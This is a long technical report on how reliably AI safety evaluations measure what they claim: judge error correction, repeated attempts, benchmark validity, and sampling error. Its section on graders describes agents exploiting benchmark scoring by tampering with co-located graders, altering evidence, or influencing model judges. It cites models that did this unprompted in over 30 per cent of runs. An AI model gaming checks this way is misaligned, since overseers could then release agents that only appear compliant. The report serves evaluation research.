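The judge is right about 94 per cent of the responses, but 60 per cent of its flags are false alarms. Because failures are rare, a judge that never flagged anything would be right 96 per cent of the time, so overall agreement is not very informative. The correction repairs the total but does not identify which 48 flags are wrong, so someone still has to read the answers if the company wants to fix individual ones.

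When failures are rare, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on specificity. If the true specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the same 8 per cent flagged would imply a failure rate of 1.4 per cent, and at 0.97 it would imply 6.5 per cent. Changing sensitivity by ten points, to 0.70 or 0.90, moves the estimate only to 4.6 or 3.5 per cent. At a specificity of 0.90 the formula returns a negative failure rate, which usually means that the calibration figures don't fit the responses the company applied them to.

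*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is then small. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, the denominator is 0.1, so every error in the flagged rate becomes ten times as large. If the judge does no better than chance, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

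The company's choice of calibration set also matters. At a 4 per cent failure rate, a random sample of 100 responses would contain about four unsafe ones, far too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity. Labelling mostly flagged responses would supply more unsafe cases, but it would make the judge look more sensitive than it is, because the sample would include few of the failures it missed. To correct for this, the staff would have to weight the flagged and unflagged responses according to their real proportions.

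Another estimator, PPI++, avoids sensitivity and specificity altogether. It starts from the failure rate that humans found in the calibration set and adjusts it by how much the judge's flagged rate differs between the full set and the calibration set:

θ = human rate in calibration set + λ × (flagged rate in full set − flagged rate in calibration set).

The analyst chooses λ to reduce the variance of the estimate. If pharmacists find 5 per cent of a random sample unsafe, the judge flags 9 per cent of that sample and 8 per cent of all responses, and λ is 0.5, the estimate is 5 + 0.5 × (8 − 9) = 4.5 per cent. This method requires fresh human labels for every model tested. With the Rogan–Gladen formula, the company could in principle calibrate the judge once and reuse the result, if the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

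### How good safety judges are

In *SARSteer*, humans and a model judge both labelled 500 responses and agreed on 90.8 per cent of them, with a kappa of 0.811. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 responses that humans labelled unsafe, giving a sensitivity of about 0.98. It also flagged 43 of the 314 that humans labelled safe, giving a specificity of about 0.86. The judge's labels gave a failure rate of 45.2 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent from the human labels. The false alarms came from responses that touched on a dangerous topic but contained nothing dangerous.

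The same judge would distort a low failure rate much more. If only 2 per cent of responses were truly unsafe and the judge's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 15 per cent.

*SARSteer* argues that the judge's bias makes the safeguard look less effective than it is. This follows if the judge has the same error rates with and without the safeguard. Subtracting one flagged rate from the other then cancels the false alarms, and the measured improvement is the true improvement multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here about 0.85. But a safeguard can change how often responses mention the dangerous topic while declining to help, and such mentions cause the false alarms. Separate error rates for the two conditions would strengthen the argument.

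*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how time framing and language affect model safety, had two safety experts check 270 responses. The experts' agreement had a kappa of 0.692, so even the reference labels were somewhat uncertain. The judge missed 26 unsafe responses, which the study reports as a false negative rate of 9.6 per cent, and wrongly flagged about 10 safe ones, which it reports as a false positive rate of 3.7 per cent. The study concludes that its attack success rates are conservative lower bounds.

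The published 9.6 and 3.7 per cent are both shares of all 270 responses, but the correction needs the misses as a share of unsafe responses and the false alarms as a share of safe ones. Calculated from the published precision (the share of flags that were right), both rates are roughly 13 per cent. A judge with these error rates understates failure only when more than about half of the responses are unsafe. If the true rate were 10 per cent, it would report about 20 per cent, and putting the published 9.6 and 3.7 per cent into the formula would lower that only to 19 per cent.

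Other judges perform much worse. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that model judges agreed with human raters 62 to 71 per cent of the time on safety. Every judge was below 60 per cent on self-harm, which is discouraging because counting refusals is least adequate there. Agreement was highest on child sexual abuse material, where the best judge reached 78 per cent. Larger models mostly agreed with humans more often than smaller ones did.

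Judges also differ in the direction of their errors. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, the judges Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while another judge did the opposite. For Fanar, misses outnumbered false alarms by about fourteen to one with one prompt and twenty to one with another. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the ratio fell to about five to one. A judge therefore needs to be recalibrated when its prompt changes, even if the underlying model is the same.

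*UDHRBench* also found that one judge's safety filter often blocked it from assessing responses, disproportionately those that violated human rights. Excluding the unassessed responses would make a model look safer. If 40 of 1,000 responses are unsafe and the judge gives no verdict on 20 of them, the apparent failure rate falls from 4 per cent to about 2, even if every verdict it gives is correct.

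### When the error rates change

The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the calibration set and in the responses under test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this limitation. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from scientific reviewers were similar, measured the judge's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 pairs, and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. If the judge is less accurate on some kinds of comment, and those kinds are more common in the full set than in the calibration set, the correction will be off by an unknown amount.

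Safety testers have particular reason to worry if style affects judges, because they usually want to compare models that write differently. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested the effect of style alone by using a language model to rewrite responses as bullet points, news or stories, then having humans label the new versions. The human labels matched the originals almost perfectly, with agreement of 1.0, 0.99 and 1.0, but the judges' error rates changed. Bullet points tended to improve the judges' performance, storytelling tended to harm it, and news had mixed effects. The effects were comparatively small for LLaMA Guard, a model built to classify unsafe content, but one style still raised its false positive rate by 0.06.

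Even a shift of that size could invalidate the medicines company's comparison. Suppose it tests a second assistant that also fails on 4 per cent of questions but writes in a style that lowers the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.89. The judge would flag 13.8 per cent of its responses. The old correction would reduce this to 11.7 per cent, so the second assistant would appear to fail nearly three times as often as the first.

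Attacks on a model also make its judges less accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges in tests of adversarial robustness, where attackers try to force harmful output from a model. Many judges performed close to random guessing, and their accuracy depended strongly on which model was under attack. Judges that researchers had validated on one model's outputs did worse on other models and defences. *SARSteer* used different judges, responses and measures of accuracy, so its 90.8 per cent agreement does not necessarily contradict these results. A validation figure from one study is weak evidence of a judge's accuracy in another.

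The evidence conflicts on whether using several judges makes scoring more reliable. *Safer or Luckier?* reports that a jury of large models agreed strongly with humans. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the average of several judges' scores for responses from Llama-3.1-8B did not clearly correlate with human ratings. One plausible explanation is that averaging cancels judges' independent mistakes, but attacks can produce strange text that misleads all the judges in the same way.

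The safest course for the medicines company is to have pharmacists label some responses from each assistant it compares, and to recalibrate whenever the judge, its prompt or the assistant's style changes. Reusing old error rates saves money but ignores differences that could bias the comparison.

### One attempt or a hundred

Even with a perfect judge, the company has to decide what counts as a failure when it asks the same question several times. Suppose the assistant answers a question unsafely on 20 per cent of tries, independently, and the company asks it five times. Three figures accurately describe this assistant: an average failure rate of 20 per cent, a 67 per cent chance of at least one unsafe answer, and a 6 per cent chance that most answers are unsafe.

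The gap grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model fails on 1 per cent of attempts, the probability of at least one failure in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A company that reports 1 per cent from single attempts and a competitor that reports 63 per cent from the worst of 100 may therefore have equally safe products.

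Nobody can reliably convert one figure into the other. The 63 per cent figure is right only if every question carries the same 1 per cent risk. An assistant could also average 1 per cent by always failing on one question in a hundred and never on the rest, and its rate over 100 attempts would still be 1 per cent. To distinguish the two assistants, the company has to repeat each question and publish the results for each one.

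The usual metric in red teaming is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them about which system is safer or which attack works better. They call some comparisons "apples-to-oranges" and argue that others rest on measurements with low validity. A comparison is apples-to-oranges if, for example, one team tries each jailbreak once and another counts a success whenever any of 100 variants works. The second attack can then look far stronger without being any better per attempt.

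Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. The company's judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe responses. If these errors were independent and each question were attempted 100 times, an assistant that never failed would still have at least one response flagged on more than 99 per cent of questions. A judge would probably repeat its mistakes on similar answers, which would lower that figure, but a person still needs to confirm the attacks marked successful in a best-of-many result.

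The right metric depends on the user. A parent who asks once about a child's dose faces a risk close to the single-attempt failure rate on legitimate questions. A determined poisoner can rephrase a request many times, so for that user the company should report the failure rate at stated numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100.

### When an agent cheats the grader

Scoring gets even harder when an agent can earn a pass without doing the task. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours on the same set of tasks, depending on how METR scored cheating.

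Evaluators can justify more than one way of scoring a run in which the model cheated. Counting the run as a failure makes sense if the question is how much honest work the model can do. It may understate the model's capability, though, because a model that found a shortcut might also have managed the task properly. Counting the run as a success overstates skill at the task, but it records that the model found a way past the grader, which is a worrying ability. Dropping the run leaves only tasks on which the model didn't cheat, and these may be unusually easy or unusually well guarded against cheating. A regulator would learn very little from a single time horizon reported without the rule for scoring cheated runs.

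Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that in April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an agent could score highly on eight agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. The agent, which the team built to exploit the benchmarks' scoring, got 100 per cent on six of them, about 98 per cent on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73 per cent on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use.

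*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to ten benchmarks with an automated auditing tool. The tool found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten, again without solving a task. Many of the flaws come from trusting the agent too much. Some graders run in the same environment as the agent, so the agent can interfere with them, and others accept evidence of success that the agent could have altered. Graders that rely on model judges can also fail because text in the agent's output may influence the verdict.

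These audits show that the graders can be exploited, but not that the published scores are false. The auditors built agents to exploit the graders, and an ordinary model might never look for a flaw. But Wang and colleagues cite METR's finding that two 2025 models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited the scoring unprompted in more than 30 per cent of evaluation runs. This is difficult to catch afterwards because the automated detectors that read agents' logs are unreliable.

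The consequences of cheating depend on what the test is for. In a test of dangerous capability, cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so a developer who trusts the score will be too cautious. In a test of whether an agent stays within its permissions, cheating can make an agent that exceeds them look compliant, and the developer may release it.

Benchmark designers can fix many of these flaws before anyone relies on the scores. Wang and colleagues offer a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions on topics such as isolation, judge robustness and permissions, and they recommend attacking a benchmark before release. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, alternating rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100 per cent to below 10 per cent. On two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, the attack tool found no working exploit after three rounds of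 repair. A different attacker might still find one, so designers would need to repeat the attacks and repairs as agents improve.

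## Checking whether scores track safety or general capability

Suppose the medicines company tests a newer model and finds that the failure rate has halved. The new model may be more careful, or it may just know more pharmacology. The company cannot tell which from one model's score. Scores from many models help, because testers can see which tests rank the models in a similar order.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

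Convergent validity means that scores on tests of the same property correlate strongly, and discriminant validity means that scores on tests of different properties do not. Testers can judge content validity by reading the items, but they need scores to check convergent and discriminant validity.

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings of the same models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For n models without ties,

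ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here are invented ranks for five assistants on the company's suite, another suite on medicines safety, and a pharmacology exam.

| Assistant | Company's suite | Second safety suite | Pharmacology exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The squared differences between the two safety suites add up to 8, so their correlation is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. The company's suite and the exam have a correlation of 0.9. The suite therefore agrees better with a test of knowledge than with another test of safety, which is the opposite of what the company wants. (Five models are far too few for a real check.)

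### Correlating safety benchmarks with a capability score

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared many safety benchmarks with general capability. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

They began with a matrix of scores, with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate the analysis.

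They then used principal component analysis to find one weight per benchmark, choosing the weights that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. (The squared weights have to add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.) This set of weights is the first principal component, and each model's total is its capability score:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where the z's are the model's rescaled scores. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, so this single number captured 70.8 per cent of the variation. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

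Finally, they ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversed any scale on which higher meant less safe, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety and capability scores. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to score as safer.

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
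| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to get past refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (three subjects) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

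For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low and conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks track capability closely.

That share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. QuALITY is a reading test that researchers used as material for experiments on supervising strong models, so its high correlation is not surprising. With only 26 models, it is also uncertain which side of the cut-off some benchmarks fall on. A correlation of 0.33 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of very roughly −0.06 to 0.64, even if the models are independent. TruthfulQA's classification is much less uncertain, with an interval of about 0.62 to 0.91.

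Sometimes the choice of metric creates the correlation. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. When Ren and colleagues measured the mismatch directly, it had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy on MMLU. When they used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, the correlation was 0.955. For a model that always states the same confidence,

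Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and assigns 60 per cent confidence to each answer is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score (lower is better) is 0.24. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time but assigns 80 per cent confidence to each answer scores 0.07. Ranking models by Brier score therefore mostly ranks them by accuracy.

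### When a correlation with capability is a problem

A safety test can correlate with capability and still be valid, because some kinds of safety depend on knowledge. An assistant without knowledge of the single-dose limit for paracetamol can't reliably warn a parent about it, so models with more knowledge should score higher on a good test of dose advice.

Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but they are mainly concerned with credit and research priorities. They argue that if a score will rise anyway as models get larger, safety researchers should work on something else, and developers shouldn't present the gain as the result of safety work. A hospital choosing an assistant has less reason to care about this distinction, since it wants fewer dosing errors whatever the cause.

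The correlation between safety and capability scores may also have a cause outside the tests. Developers who can afford the most computing power may also spend the most on safety training. Their models would then do well on both kinds of test, even if each test measured exactly what it should.

A low correlation with capability does not show that a test is good, since random scores would also have a correlation of about zero. A strongly negative correlation is ambiguous too. WMDP, for example, is a multiple-choice knowledge test with the scale reversed, so it tracks capability as closely as ETHICS does. Ren and colleagues regard it as resistant to safetywashing because its safety score falls as models improve. Tracking capability is reasonable for a test of hazardous knowledge, but the score does not show whether a model would share what it knows.

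To find out more, the medicines company could start by removing capability from the comparison statistically. If r(A,B) is the correlation between two safety suites and C is capability, the partial correlation is

(r(A,B) − r(A,C) × r(B,C)) / √((1 − r(A,C)²)(1 − r(B,C)²)).

Suppose both suites correlate at 0.8 with capability and at 0.7 with each other. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is 0.06/0.36, or about 0.17, so capability accounts for most of their agreement. If they correlated at 0.9 with each other, the partial correlation would be about 0.72, and the suites would share something besides capability, which might be carefulness or only a common format.

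An experiment would give stronger evidence. The company could train a version of its assistant to help anyone who wants to hurt somebody, without changing its knowledge of pharmacology. If the failure rate barely rose, the suite would be missing something central to harmlessness. The company could also train another version on pharmacology alone and see how much the score improved. Finally, it could compare equally capable assistants to see whether those that score better on the suite give fewer wrong doses in real conversations that pharmacists have reviewed.

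### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran both checks on a newer and larger collection of 53 models and 56 benchmarks. The team includes researchers from Stanford, the University of Michigan and Microsoft Research. According to TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, they were due to present the work at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in San Francisco in October 2026.

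They grouped the benchmarks by what each is meant to measure. Seventeen capability benchmarks fell into four groups, including reasoning and knowledge, and 39 safety benchmarks fell into seven, including refusal, bias and privacy. They then dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four on which answer formatting had distorted the rankings, leaving 48.

The safety benchmarks did poorly on convergence. Their average correlation within a group was 0.29 lower than that of the capability benchmarks, and many pairs of refusal or bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. The capability benchmarks failed on discrimination. Except in summarisation, two benchmarks from the same capability group correlated no more strongly, on average, than two from different groups. Desai and colleagues found both patterns among models released before October 2024 and among those released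 since.

Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tracked capability more closely than they tracked other kinds of safety. This fits Ren and colleagues' earlier results, but the average difference was only 0.04, which is weak evidence about any one benchmark.

Scores on refusal and over-refusal tests diverged, as the tests' designers intended. Their average correlation was −0.42, with both scales set so that higher is better. Models that declined more harmful requests also tended to decline more legitimate ones, like assistant A at the start of the report.

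Low agreement within a group is not always a fault. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. The medicines company's definition of failure is similar, because an assistant can respect every dose limit and still fail to recommend urgent help after an overdose. Tests of those two clauses might well disagree, which is another reason to report the clauses separately.

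High agreement between two tests can also mislead, because it may come only from a shared method. Desai and colleagues found that gender-bias and race-bias scores from the same benchmark agreed far more closely than gender-bias scores from different benchmarks. They also used a regression to predict how closely each pair of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would agree. A shared scoring format had about twice the weight of a shared subject (0.275 against 0.138). When they divided scoring formats only into model judges and everything else, the effect of a shared subject disappeared.

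That last result is hard to interpret. All but one of the refusal benchmarks use a model judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do, so the data can hardly separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the subject matter. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests, but it is only one benchmark.

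### BBQ and the unanswerable question

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, contains multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong from the options John, Maria and "not answerable". The correct answer is "not answerable" because the passage gives no information about strength. A model that relies on the stereotype will choose John.

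According to TecnoAndroid, Sanmi Koyejo, one of the Stanford researchers, objects that a biased model can pass by spotting the trick and an unbiased model can fail by missing it. Either kind of model can therefore pass or fail, so accuracy is weak evidence about bias here.

| Model | Notices that the passage gives no answer? | Likely answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Yes | Not answerable | Correct |
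| Unbiased | Yes | Not answerable | Correct |
| Biased | No | John | Wrong |
| Unbiased | No | John or Maria | Wrong |

BBQ also has a bias score, which accounts for whether wrong answers follow the stereotype. It can help distinguish between the two models that don't notice the trick, but not between the two that do. Developers more commonly report accuracy.

Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ accuracy belongs with bias or with reasoning by calculating its average absolute correlation with each group. The correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning than with bias (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). As a control, they applied the same procedure to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. It stayed firmly in the over-refusal group, so the procedure doesn't simply reassign every safety test to capability.

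The trick may not explain the whole result. BBQ also contains items that supply the missing fact, which makes them ordinary reading questions, and BBQ accuracy averages both kinds. In the 2024 data from Ren and colleagues, the items that supplied the fact correlated with capability at 0.77, and the ambiguous items at −0.37. BBQ accuracy may therefore resemble reasoning mainly because half of its items test reading. Separate correlations for the two halves on the newer models would help settle this.

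Under either explanation, the averaged accuracy is poor evidence about bias. Desai and colleagues report that the benchmark was the only one for bias in the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The medicines company could run the same check on its own suite fairly cheaply, because Desai and colleagues published their scores. It would need to run its 400 questions on perhaps 20 of the same models and compare the resulting ranking with the models' rankings on knowledge, reasoning and refusal. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.07 to 0.77, so only large differences between correlations would mean much.

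### Separating capabilities from model size

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for a general ability that may raise scores on many benchmarks at once. It isn't clear what such a factor represents. The capability score in *Safetywashing* closely followed training compute, so it could partly reflect scale.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) proposes a "structured capabilities model" that combines two existing approaches. Factor models, which psychologists use to study human abilities, explain scores on many tests by a few hidden capabilities plus error specific to each test. They leave out the size of the language model, so a factor that looks like reasoning may really be size. Scaling laws predict performance from size or training compute. A recent extension of them extracts capabilities from benchmark scores by principal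 component analysis, but it doesn't account for errors specific to one benchmark, such as those caused by a confusing instruction.

In the combined model, size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with room for error at both steps:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

adjusted score = sum of (loading × capability) + benchmark-specific error.

A loading is the strength of the link between a capability and a benchmark. The adjustment accounts for guessing and for the S-shaped curve along which scores usually rise. Its core is log((score − c)/(1 − score)), where c is the score from pure guessing. On a four-option test, c is 0.25, so a score of 0.625, halfway between guessing and a perfect score, becomes 0.

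Kearns fitted the structured model to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language problems. In an ordinary factor model, one factor explained 72 per cent of the tasks' shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns interprets the dominant factor in the ordinary model as a proxy for model size that the structured model removes.

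The results only partly support this. Kearns also fitted a version with the adjusted scores but no information about size, and its three largest factors explained 41, 37 and 14 per cent, almost the same split as with size. The adjustment alone therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size improved the two measures of fit that penalise complexity but worsened the other four.

Kearns also tested prediction by withholding one task at a time, fitting on the lowest 80 per cent of its scores and predicting the rest. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the principal-component method and 3.56 for size alone. The gap between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70 per cent of it came from one task.

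None of the 19 tasks measures safety, so the thesis doesn't show whether safety has a factor of its own. Researchers could add safety benchmarks to the data and see whether those benchmarks group together after controlling for model size. They would have to leave out the many commercial models whose developers don't publish parameter counts.

### Agent benchmarks and usefulness

Capability can also make an agent look less safe, because carrying out a harmful task takes competence. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour and ran four of them on twelve models. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, and ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to meet a target.

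The four benchmarks ranked the models differently. Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, and got 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25, so there is no sign of agreement. A developer whose agent ranks first on one of these benchmarks can't conclude that it is the safest agent in general.

This does not make any of the four invalid, because they cover three different risks, and tests of different risks can reasonably disagree. A test of convergence would check whether AgentDojo and InjecAgent agree, since they target the same risk, and a single figure for all four can't show that. Capability could also push the rankings in opposite directions, if more capable agents are better at noticing hidden instructions but better at completing harmful tasks too.

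Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure safety but not whether the agent does anything useful. Another 12 report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them in one score, and one tests for over-refusal. Some benchmarks fall near the boundaries between categories, so these counts could shift slightly.

An incompetent agent can look safe on the 24 safety-only benchmarks, just like the agent that crashes at its first step. In WASP, a test of web agents against hidden instructions, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86 per cent of cases, but agents often lacked the skill to complete the attacker's task. WASP calls this "security by incompetence", and a more capable agent would lose that protection.

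Measuring usefulness alongside safety can reverse a ranking. Suppose the medicines company gives two agents 100 prescription orders each. The first completes 20 and breaks a safety rule on two of them, while the second completes 80 and breaks a rule on four. A safety-only benchmark would rank the first agent higher, with fewer violations, although it breaks a rule on 10 per cent of the orders it completes, compared with 5 per cent for the second.

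## Sampling error and saturation

Pharmacists mark the medicines assistant's answers to the 200 legitimate questions and find that eight answers are unsafe, a failure rate of 4 per cent. Another 200 questions from the same logs would probably have given a slightly different rate, even with the same assistant and pharmacists. Before the company bases a claim on the 4 per cent figure, it needs to know how far the true rate could be from it.

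### The margin around a failure rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the testers could have asked. The score on the sample then estimates the score on the whole pool, and the standard error measures how much that estimate typically varies from one draw to the next. For a failure rate p on n independent questions,

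standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.04 and n = 200, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. Roughly 95 per cent of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the company can report 4 per cent ± 2.7 points. It would need four times as many questions to halve that margin. This formula is slightly inaccurate with so few failures. The Wilson interval, which handles rates near 0 or 1 better, runs from 2.0 to 7.7 per cent.

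The margin of error covers only chance variation in which questions were sampled. It doesn't cover a vague definition, missing kinds of question or the judge's mistakes. It also means less for the harmful half of the suite, because the staff wrote those questions themselves rather than sampling them at random.

The calculation assumes that the 200 questions are independent. Suppose the staff had instead taken 40 scenarios and worded each one in five ways. An assistant that doesn't know the single-dose limit for ibuprofen will probably fail several wordings of the same question, so the extra wordings add less evidence than new scenarios would. With m wordings per scenario and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same scenario, the variance of the failure rate grows by a factor of

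1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 3. The margin is multiplied by √3, to about ± 4.7 points, and the 200 questions provide about as much information as 67 independent ones.

Miller measured this effect on real tests with Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its correct standard error was three times the naive one. MGSM has 250 school math problems, each in ten languages. Its correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. The 2,500 answers therefore gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. A company that translates its safety suite into ten languages learns something about the model's behavior in each one, but gets much less than ten times the evidence about the model overall.

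Miller splits the variance into differences between questions and randomness in the answers to each question. Asking each question several times reduces only the randomness. If every medicines question had the same 4 per cent chance of failure, asking each one five times would cut the margin of error from ± 2.7 to ± 1.2 points. If the assistant always failed on the same eight questions and never on the others, the margin would stay at ± 2.7 points however often the company repeated them.

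Testers can also remove the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary. Miller advises against this unless the lower temperature is the subject of study. In a safety test, lowering the temperature could hide failures. An assistant that answers a question unsafely one time in five may look safe when it always gives its most likely answer, but customers will still sometimes get the unsafe answer at the normal setting.

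### Comparing two assistants on the same questions

Suppose the old assistant failed 16 of the 200 questions and its replacement fails 8. If the company treats the two results as separate samples, it can get the standard error of the difference by adding the squared standard errors and taking the square root. The improvement is 4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of ± 4.6, so the company can't rule out that the failure rate stayed the same.

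This method ignores the fact that both assistants answered the same questions. The company can also look at which questions each one failed.

| | New assistant fails | New assistant passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant fails | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Old assistant passes | 1 | 183 | 184 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

The assistants differ on only ten questions, and the new one does better on nine of them. If b questions defeat only the old assistant and c defeat only the new one, the standard error of the difference is

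√[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n].

The improvement is now 4 ± 3.0 points, an interval that excludes zero. If the two assistants were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as nine to one would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

The benefit of pairing depends on how much the failures overlap. If the assistants had only one failed question in common, about what chance would produce, the margin would stay near ± 4.6. When two models' scores have equal variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a share equal to the correlation between the scores, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half. Outsiders can make a paired comparison only if developers publish results for each question, not just overall percentages.

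NIST's later guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), fits a generalised linear mixed model to all the answers at once. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the language model's skill plus the question's easiness, with further terms for things that questions share, such as a scenario. The method estimates how hard each question is and how much of the variation comes from each source. The medicines company could use that breakdown to decide whether to pay for more scenarios or more repeats.

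ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports that the guidance responds to practices that rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty properly. The analysis covered 22 models on three benchmarks, according to Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*. For a single assistant and 200 independent questions, the simple formula should give much the same answer with less work.

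### When nothing fails

Now suppose the assistant handles all 200 harmful requests safely. The formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that the company knows the failure rate exactly. A more sensible approach is to ask how high the true rate could be before a clean run became implausible. The chance of n clean independent trials is (1 − p)^n, and setting it to 5 per cent gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or approximately p = 3/n.

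If a model has no failures in 200 trials, the upper 95 per cent bound on its failure rate is about 1.5 per cent. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials with no failures, or about 474,000 with one.

These figures also assume independent trials and a perfect judge. If the 200 requests were 40 scenarios, each worded five ways, and the five wordings always passed or failed together, the bound would be about 7 per cent. If the 200 requests were independent but the judge missed one failure in five, the bound would be about 1.9 per cent.

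The 1.5 per cent bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, so an assistant with a clean run may fail far less often. But a company that claims a lower rate needs other evidence. Red-teamers find rare failures faster because they look where they expect to find them, but their success rate doesn't show how common those failures are in ordinary use.

### Why a nearly perfect score carries little information

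Item response theory, which exam designers use, explains why a test stops separating models near the top of its scale. It gives each model a position θ on a hidden scale, such as ability or safety, and gives each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, meaning how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

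A small rise in θ increases P at a rate of aP(1 − P), and the variance of a single answer is P(1 − P). The information in an item is the square of the first divided by the second:

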